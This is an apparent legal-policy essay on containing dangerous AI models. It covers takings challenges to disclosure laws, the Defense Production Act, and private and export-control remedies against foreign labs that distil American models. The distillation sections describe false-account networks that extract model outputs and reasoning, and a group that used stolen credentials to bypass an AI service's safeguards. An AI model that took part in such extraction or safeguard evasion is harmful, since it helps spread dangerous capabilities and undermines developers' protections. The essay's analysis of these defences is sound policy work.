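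Its customers would have had an even weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel at a low price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. Legion LegalTech's contract to use Fable 5 looks much like Omnia's contract for steel.

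### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The main ongoing dispute over trade secrets and AI is about disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including where it came from, how much there is and how they processed it. The law took effect in January 2026 but covers models released since January 2022. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025.

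xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes two takings arguments. The company contends that forced publication appropriates its right to exclude others, which should be an automatic taking. If the court prefers the *Penn Central* factors, xAI says that it began investing in early 2023, a year before anyone introduced the bill, and that only competitors would know how to use the information.

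Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary would reveal any secret. A company with a new way of filtering data can say that it filters its data without explaining how. He adds that publication destroys a secret without transferring it to the government, so it fits poorly with the cases on appropriation. He knows of no successful claim of an automatic taking of trade secrets, although one judge in *Philip Morris* accepted that theory.

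Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI's case, because a company can't plan for a rule that doesn't exist yet. But he also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published training data summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why publishing a similar one would harm it more.

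In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-data transparency law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own data or methods to be unusually sensitive.

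The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime. Winning the appeal would only suspend the law for xAI until the trial court decides the full case.

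The drugmakers' case could matter more. Their trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*. It objects to the Ninth Circuit's view that drugmakers have no reasonable expectation that the state will keep their secrets, because their industry is heavily regulated. By the same reasoning, AI companies' claims would weaken as governments regulated them more. xAI filed a brief in the case in March, according to the Supreme Court's docket page, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

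A win for xAI on its takings argument would do little to stop a ban on publishing weights. CAIDP, a policy group that supports AB 2013, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that the law does not require developers to disclose weights or source code. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI's free-speech argument threatens other AI laws more than its takings argument does. A takings ruling could still affect containment indirectly. If publishing any safety report could lead to a claim for compensation, regulators would keep more reports secret, and outsiders could not check the regulators' decisions.

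### The Defense Production Act

The government can also force a company to supply a model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry for national defence.

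Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act gives the president two main powers over suppliers. He can put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's, which is routine. He can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper between military and civilian users.

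How far these powers extend depends on what the Pentagon wants. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that an unrestricted Claude is a product it does not sell to anyone, and the Act does not clearly let the government demand new products. Rozenshtein thinks the government has the slightly better argument because the allocation power is broad. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product and would also raise free-speech questions.

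The government would normally pay for what it ordered under the Act, so the Takings Clause would matter mainly if it paid too little. If it paid $100 million for a service that would have cost other customers $300 million, Anthropic could sue for the difference. Under *Omnia*, customers displaced by the order would struggle to win compensation from the government, and the Act protects a supplier from having to pay them damages for obeying an order.

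The Act could also help with containment, because a president might try to use its allocation power to decide who may use a scarce and dangerous model, much as the government once rationed copper. No court has tested this use. The power is also temporary, and when Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026. Rozenshtein found the threat hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, since an order under the Act would be based on the country's need for the company's technology.

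### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies in what he calls a one-time tax. He argues that the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment, and that a few billionaires should not control such an important technology.

The law professor Ilya Somin says in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that seizing stock from AI companies would be a taking rather than a tax. Stock is private property, he writes, and taking half of someone's house is a taking even if the owner keeps the other half. He argues that a tax takes a share of income or value, but Sanders openly wants control of the companies. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to make it one, the government could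 take any business by demanding control rights as payment.

Somin is probably right that the plan would require payment. His objection still allows public ownership at a fair price, but that price would be very high. Half of a hypothetical $800 billion company would cost $400 billion, while the government would probably owe no compensation for banning publication of the company's most dangerous model. Ownership would give the government benefits beyond containment, including a share of the profits, but a government that only wanted to stop the weights from spreading would be overpaying.

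Somin also opposes the plan as policy, because state control would concentrate power over a dangerous technology in politicians' hands. He prefers restricting dangerous uses. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in companies such as Intel through pressure and subsidies, and has considered doing the same with AI companies. Somin thinks this method is also open to legal challenge, but less obviously unconstitutional than outright confiscation.

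### Laws that reduce the bill

Congress can write an AI law in ways that make compensation claims less likely to succeed. The simplest, which Musser draws from *Monsanto*, is not to promise secrecy. If a developer applies for a government licence under a statute that warns that the regulator may publish its test results, it can't easily claim that it expected them to stay secret. But developers may then tell the regulator as little as possible. A law could instead keep sensitive information between the developer and the regulator. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve, although it also lets them hide things the public might want to know.

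A statute can also set up its own procedure for claiming payment. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court approved a system in which companies first had to go to arbitration over the value of their data. Musser thinks a court is unlikely to strike down a whole statute if it includes such a procedure. The Massachusetts tobacco law, which was struck down, had none. Inventors subject to secrecy orders already have a compensation procedure, though they have found it hard to use. For a deployment ban, Congress could set a formula in advance, such as a share of the past year's revenue from the model. A court could still award more if the formula fell short of market value.

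The timing of a restriction may matter most, because a developer that learns in 2027 that the government may restrict any model above a certain hacking ability can consider that risk before it spends $2 billion on training. Hattingh argues that expectations in the AI industry are still forming, so legislators can shape them now. An early law does not prevent every claim, however. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that someone who acquires land after a restriction takes effect may still challenge it, since otherwise a state could end all future claims by passing a severe law and waiting for the land to change hands.

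Musser also suggests regulating results instead of demanding information. A rule that a model must be unable to complete a set of hacking tasks before release doesn't require the company to reveal how it trained the model. Governments can also rely on older exceptions for emergencies and public health, but nobody knows whether courts would extend them to AI.

### The objection from unconstitutional conditions

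Several of these designs depend on the developer accepting a restriction in return for permission to sell. Some scholars object that the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have refused altogether. Otherwise, a state could make every restaurant hand over its recipes in return for permission to open, and claim that the owners had agreed.

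The Supreme Court has developed this doctrine mainly in cases about building permits. If a city demands part of an owner's land in exchange for a permit, the demand must relate to the harm the building would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. It is less clear whether the same test governs permission to sell a product. In *Monsanto* the Court let the EPA demand data in return for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne* the government argued that growers had likewise chosen to enter the raisin market. The Court distinguished raisins, "a healthy snack", from dangerous pesticides, and held that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government may require growers to give up a constitutional right in exchange.

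Unlike a model that corrects spelling, a model that can break into hospital networks is more like a pesticide than a raisin. The government could probably require the hacking model's owner to hand over safety tests, secure the weights and promise not to publish them, since each condition addresses the danger that justifies the licence. If it also demanded 10% of the company's stock, the company could object that public ownership of its shares would not protect hospitals.

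## Reaching foreign acquirers: private claims and export controls compared

A laboratory in China can distil an American model through accounts in false names, without sending anyone to the United States. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American law lets the developer sue such a laboratory and the government punish it, but the laboratory's staff, computers and bank accounts are mostly abroad.

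### The distillation campaigns

By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes networks that immediately replace any account a developer closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

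According to CNAS, distillers not only imitate the answers of stronger American models but also trick the models into revealing their step-by-step reasoning, use them to clean errors out of training data, and have them grade another model's attempts at hard problems.

It is hard to say how much the Chinese companies gained. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens in one of the datasets behind DeepSeek's R1. It says that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger than that dataset, but a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's own share would be smaller than the R1 dataset. CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect directly, because that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data,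 at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Its better argument is that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep paying for these campaigns if they got nothing from them.

The campaigns continued after February. By September, Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone.

### Suing a laboratory abroad

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou opens 5,000 false accounts with an American developer in March, finishes collecting answers in May, and publishes the weights of its new model on 1 September. The developer notices in May and sues in California on 1 June. (The laboratory and the dates are invented.)

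The court first needs jurisdiction over the laboratory, which generally requires the laboratory to have dealt deliberately with the place where the court sits. For claims under federal law, a court can sometimes count a foreign company's dealings with the United States as a whole. Thousands of accounts with an American company should be enough, and the developer's terms may also say that customers accept its local courts. But the laboratory will deny that the accounts were its own, so the developer has to link the false names on them to the laboratory.

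A developer that runs its own service can see the payment details, network addresses and timing of requests. It sees much less when customers reach its model through a cloud company. CNAS points out that requests made to Claude through Amazon's cloud go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share them with the model's developer. If a distiller spreads its accounts over several such services, each service holds only part of the evidence.

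The developer must also formally serve the laboratory with the lawsuit. China accepts foreign court papers through its justice ministry, which can take a year, although American judges sometimes allow faster methods such as email. Evidence is harder to get. The laboratory's training records would show what it did with the answers, but Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. If the laboratory doesn't appear in court, the developer can win by default, but it still won't have seen the records.

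### *Motorola v. Hytera* and worldwide damages

American statutes usually apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress did so for trade secrets in 18 U.S.C. 1837, which extends the law to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Congress wrote this provision for the 1996 criminal law and left it unchanged when it added civil claims to the same chapter in 2016.

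In the leading case, Hytera, a company in Shenzhen, hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential files with them. Hytera used the files to build competing two-way radios, which it sold around the world. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that promoting the radios at American trade shows was enough to bring Hytera's worldwide sales under American law, and upheld about $407 million in trade-secret damages.

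Clifner (2025), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, thinks the court went too far by not requiring Motorola to show that the promotion in the United States caused the foreign losses. On that reading, he argues, an Italian company that stole a secret from a Spanish one could owe worldwide damages in an American court because it had registered for an American trade show, even if it never attended. Copyright, patent and trademark law all require a closer connection. Clifner blames the court for equating "offense" with misappropriation, which includes every later use of the secret. He would limit "offense" to the improper acquisition, so that American law would cover foreign conduct only if the defendant did something in the United States to help it get the secret.

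Clifner's objection is reasonable for radios, but it would probably not protect the laboratory in Hangzhou. A distiller acquires the answers by opening accounts with an American company and querying its servers, so it acts in the United States when it acquires them. It could weaken that connection by buying access through an intermediary and a European data centre. The developer would find it harder to prove that distillation is misappropriation at all, because a distiller takes answers rather than the kind of files that Hytera's engineers took.

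### Import bans

The developer could also go to the US International Trade Commission. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the commission block imports if they result from unfair competition that injures an American industry. Its orders stop the goods at the border, so the developer doesn't have to collect anything from the foreign company.

*TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011) concerned a trade-secret theft that took place entirely in China. Amsted, an American maker of railway wheels, had licensed a secret process to Chinese foundries. TianRui failed to get its own licence and hired nine employees away from one of those foundries. The commission banned imports of TianRui's wheels for ten years. A divided appeals court upheld the ban, reasoning that the statute regulates imports and that the commission was not trying to police labour relations in China.

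Model weights, unlike the wheels, can enter the country without passing through a port. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company made digital models of patients' teeth in Pakistan and sent them to Texas over the internet. The same appeals court held that the commission had no power to block these transmissions, because the "articles" in Section 337 are material things. A ban could therefore cover a robot that arrives with the laboratory's model inside it, but not a download of the model. The commission also takes more than a year to decide most cases, and the president can reject its orders for policy reasons.

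### What a court order could still contain

If the developer wins $300 million, it has to find assets to collect the money from. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. Its courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, when a court in Wuhan accepted a California judgment over a share sale. But guidance from China's highest court excludes intellectual-property and unfair-competition cases from the rules that have made enforcement easier, and Chinese law treats trade-secret claims as unfair-competition claims. The guidance also lets courts refuse to enforce damages that exceed the actual loss.

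Hytera was easier to pressure because it wanted American customers. In April 2024 a judge in Chicago fined it $1 million a day and ordered it to stop selling two-way radios anywhere in the world because it was pursuing a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen. Hytera withdrew that lawsuit, and the appeals court suspended the sanctions. A laboratory that sells access to American companies has something similar to lose, but one that gives its weights away may not.

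Even if a court awarded damages, they would come too late to contain the capability. On 1 June the laboratory in Hangzhou had the answers but had not yet trained its model on all of them. An order at that point forbidding it to use them could have contained the capability, if the laboratory had obeyed. By 1 September people in dozens of countries could download the trained model.

The developer has a better chance against the intermediaries. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people who had used stolen credentials to get past the safeguards on its AI service. A court in Virginia quickly let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and Microsoft later traced members to Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A developer could use the same approach against an account network with servers or payment processors in the United States, and interrupt a campaign while it is still running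 instead of suing over it for years afterwards.

### The Entity List and foreign-made chips

Nobody may send items covered by the EAR to a foreign company on the Entity List without a government licence. BIS can add the laboratory to the list without filing a lawsuit or proving its case in public. The listing takes effect even if the laboratory never appears in court and owns nothing in the United States.

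For some listed companies, the rule also covers goods made abroad. A chip from a Taiwanese foundry is subject to the EAR if the foundry made it with specified American technology, software or equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 companies in all. Foundries then needed a government licence to send them chips, even though neither the foundry nor the customer was American.

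This works because losing its American equipment would hurt the foundry far more than losing one customer. BIS gets no comparable leverage from the laboratory's model. The Diffusion Rule did extend the foreign-product idea to weights trained abroad on advanced American chips, but it excluded published weights, and BIS never enforced it.

A listing restricts what others send to the laboratory but does not stop the laboratory from releasing dangerous model weights. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes what Zhipu has published since. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.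 A US standards agency called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. The gap in this case was five months, which fits AISI's July estimate, although AISI had not predicted when open models would match Mythos. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it did not contain a Mythos-like ability for even six months.

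Listing the laboratory could also expose the developer to a civil penalty. If answering a prompt is an export, as the June 2026 order assumed, a developer that unknowingly answers prompts from a listed company's false accounts has exported to that company without a government licence.

### Sanctions for stealing a private right

Financial sanctions go further than a listing. They freeze the target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Banks in other countries often refuse a sanctioned customer too, because they need access to dollars.

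The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, punishes trade secret theft with sanctions. Each year the president must tell Congress which foreign persons knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of an American's trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. He must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company he names, such as freezing its assets, cutting off bank loans or adding it to the Entity List.

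The owner doesn't have to sue for sanctions to be imposed and cannot call them off, although the president can waive them in the national interest. The Act therefore works as a public-law control, but it depends on a private right because it uses the definition of a trade secret in the statute that owners sue under. If the developer has published its weights, nobody can steal them within the meaning of the Act. If distillation turns out not to be misappropriation, sanctions become hard to justify, however much the laboratory gained.

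Like the Entity List, sanctions mainly affect the laboratory's suppliers, customers and banks. Freezing the laboratory's assets does not remove the weights from other people's computers. Sanctions may not even stop Americans from downloading the weights, since the main sanctions statute exempts informational materials.

### Washington's answer to distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. It accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It committed the administration to sharing intelligence with American developers, working out defences with them, and exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that none of this had yet imposed consequences on anyone in China.

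The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch decides which companies have run extraction campaigns and who supplied their false accounts.
2. It puts them on a public list of attackers and reports to Congress, with updates for three years.
3. A committee of officials votes on whether to add them, and affiliates in which they own a majority, to the Entity List.
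4. The president may freeze their property, but doesn't have to.

Just Security defends the president's discretion in the last stage, because a laboratory has more reason to stop if stopping might spare it from sanctions. That is plausible, but the same discretion lets a president lift the sanctions in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that its definition of an attack relies heavily on breaches of a developer's terms of service. Those terms differ between companies, change often, and forbid many harmless things. She would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Her change would also stop developers from widening or narrowing a federal sanctions law by editing their own terms, which the bill as written would allow. She also wants the government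 to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list, since the evidence would come largely from the companies that want the sanctions.

Congress has not completed any of this legislation. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging it to pass the House bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Four senators, two from each party, introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act, on 5 August. It would have the government expose foreign distillers and would authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). No vote on it has been reported. A third bill, from October, would have federal standards officials write guidance for developers (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*,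 2026).

The executive branch could list the laboratories without a new law. It had not done so over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

A statement from the US antitrust agencies would be a smaller step and might help sooner. Developers hesitate to warn one another about suspicious accounts because competitors who exchange information risk an antitrust case. In 2014 the agencies said jointly that sharing technical information about cyberattacks should not be a problem. The Just Security article was written by an employee of the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the agencies to say the same about distillation. Issuing the statement would take almost no work, and it would let one company close an account network on the day another company finds it.

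### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its chip controls apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The controls covered chips going to a subsidiary but not chips that somebody else owned and rented out.

The rule that took effect on 19 November extends the government licence requirement to chips for data centres that rent "significant" computing to Chinese companies. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licences, according to Johnson (2026). *Commerce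 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes the rule's stated aim of undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models.

The threshold would hurt training by making large runs very slow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 750 H100s manage about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights, would take more than ten years, and a run of 10²⁵ would take a little over one.

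Running a finished model takes much less computing than training one. A model with 3 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 3 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 38 of them can hold the model and 750 can hold 19 copies, each of which can serve many users. In practice, 750 chips would hold fewer copies, because each copy also needs working memory. The rule may delay the laboratory's next model, but anyone who has this year's model can still rent enough computing to run it.

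The laboratory might also rent chips from several data centres that each stay below the threshold. Scattered chips are poorly suited to one large training run but good enough for smaller experiments and for preparing distilled data.

### Are Chinese models late?

Reuters reported on 26 November that developers' safeguards and the chip rules were both slowing Chinese laboratories (published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, but was behind schedule. One source said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new computing rule could push the launch from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. Reuters also reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases,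 could take twelve or more if it lost all access to computing abroad.

In October, Anthropic described its own safeguards against distillation, which are neither a lawsuit nor an export control. According to Zhou, it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, built a system to detect bulk extraction, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic said that this cut the reasoning a distiller could extract by 90 to 99%, and that the detector wrongly flagged fewer than one case in a thousand. If that rate applied to accounts, a company with 10 million honest customers could still wrongly flag thousands of them. Anthropic also gave up revenue, and it could drop the safeguards at any time.

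Reuters' reporting is the best public evidence so far that these measures delay Chinese models, but it relies on a few anonymous people who are in a position to know and also have a reason to blame Washington for a missed deadline. AI companies miss release dates for many reasons. GLM-5.5 was already late when the computing rule came into force, so the rule can't explain the original delay, and the sources' claims about its effects are forecasts. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is based on a complete loss of foreign computing, which has not happened.

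The laboratories are also adapting. According to Constantin (2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*), Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. It is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. It has also released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap. This model has a quarter as many weights as GLM-5.5, and Zhipu says it performs as well as models three or four times its size.

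One developer's safeguards protect its own model but do much less to contain the capability, because a distiller moves to whichever strong model is easiest to copy. If Moonshot chose Muse Spark Open, it could run the weights on its own computers, and Meta couldn't cut off its access by closing an account.

### Limits that both systems share

If the laboratory in Hangzhou had built its model without using anyone else's, the developer would have no claim against it, and a law on distillers would not cover it. BIS could still list the laboratory, for example for supplying the Chinese military. Chip controls would also slow it, since they apply regardless of how a company learned to build a model. Against an honest competitor, export controls therefore have a clear advantage over private claims, but they can only delay it.

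Neither private claims nor export controls can contain weights that a foreign company has published, for the same reasons that apply to an American developer's weights, and other laboratories can use them to build their own models. Just Security describes a cascade in which a few Chinese companies extract abilities from American models and then publish their own weights and methods, which benefits others that never opened a false account. Listing the companies that did the extraction does not undo what the others have learned from them.

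Both systems also need help from other countries. False accounts can go through almost any country, and Maldonado wants Britain, Japan, Canada and France to join the United States in acting against the companies behind the accounts. A data centre operator in Malaysia obeys American chip rules because it wants more American chips, and the Malaysian government has no duty to check the operator's customers for Washington. If Europe lets Moonshot rent computing there, BIS can threaten the supply of new chips but can't easily switch off those already installed.

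China can retaliate, and the threat has already changed American rules. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder to evade a listing through a subsidiary. China then announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals that American industry depends on. After the two governments reached a truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the ownership rule, and the suspension has since been extended. The United States has also loosened its chip controls. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials have decided case by case whether to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, instead of presuming refusal.

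A private claim is less exposed to this kind of bargaining, because the developer doesn't need rare earths from Beijing to keep its lawsuit going. (It may have investors and suppliers who do.)

### Keeping Chinese models out of American systems

Even if the United States cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model, it can still restrict who uses it at home. The House committees' report looks at why American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) choose Chinese open-weight models. The models appeal to the companies because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

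The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Replacing it later took a $5 billion programme. They think a model would be harder to remove, because a company can download, modify and rename it, and build it into other products without saying where it came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include a list of the AI components inside each product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

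Zhou describes two proposals that would turn some of this into law. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or buy software built on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would make the Defense Department stop using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, and any models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. Congress had enacted neither by mid-October, and there was no general ban on using Chinese models. Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

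The rule on derived models would be hard to apply if a contractor trained its own model on DeepSeek's answers, because an inspector would face the same problem of proof that an American developer faces against Moonshot. If the contractor fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights instead, an expert could compare its file with the original.

These limits can protect a federal agency from hidden flaws in a model and from depending on a Chinese supplier, which is a sensible aim, but they do very little to contain dangerous capabilities. The committees cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, and a ban on Chinese models in American government contracts would not have affected him. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting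 foreign access to China's most advanced models. Restricting access before the models are released would contain them better than anything Congress is considering, because the developers would still hold the only copies and the Chinese government has power over the developers.

For the laboratory in Hangzhou, the five questions give these answers:

| | Private claims | Export controls and sanctions |
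|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer chooses whether to sue, and a court or the trade commission rules | The Commerce Department, the Treasury or the president |
| Acts covered | Wrongfully taking, using or disclosing a secret, breaking the terms of service, and importing goods made with a stolen secret | Supplying the laboratory with chips, technology, money or services |
| Who can waive it | The developer | The government, including as part of a trade deal |
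| Whom it binds | The laboratory on paper, but in practice only if it has assets or customers within reach | American companies, and foreign suppliers that depend on American technology or dollars |
| On breach | Damages, an injunction or an import ban, none of which recalls published weights | Fines or prison for the supplier, while the laboratory loses chips and banking but keeps its model |
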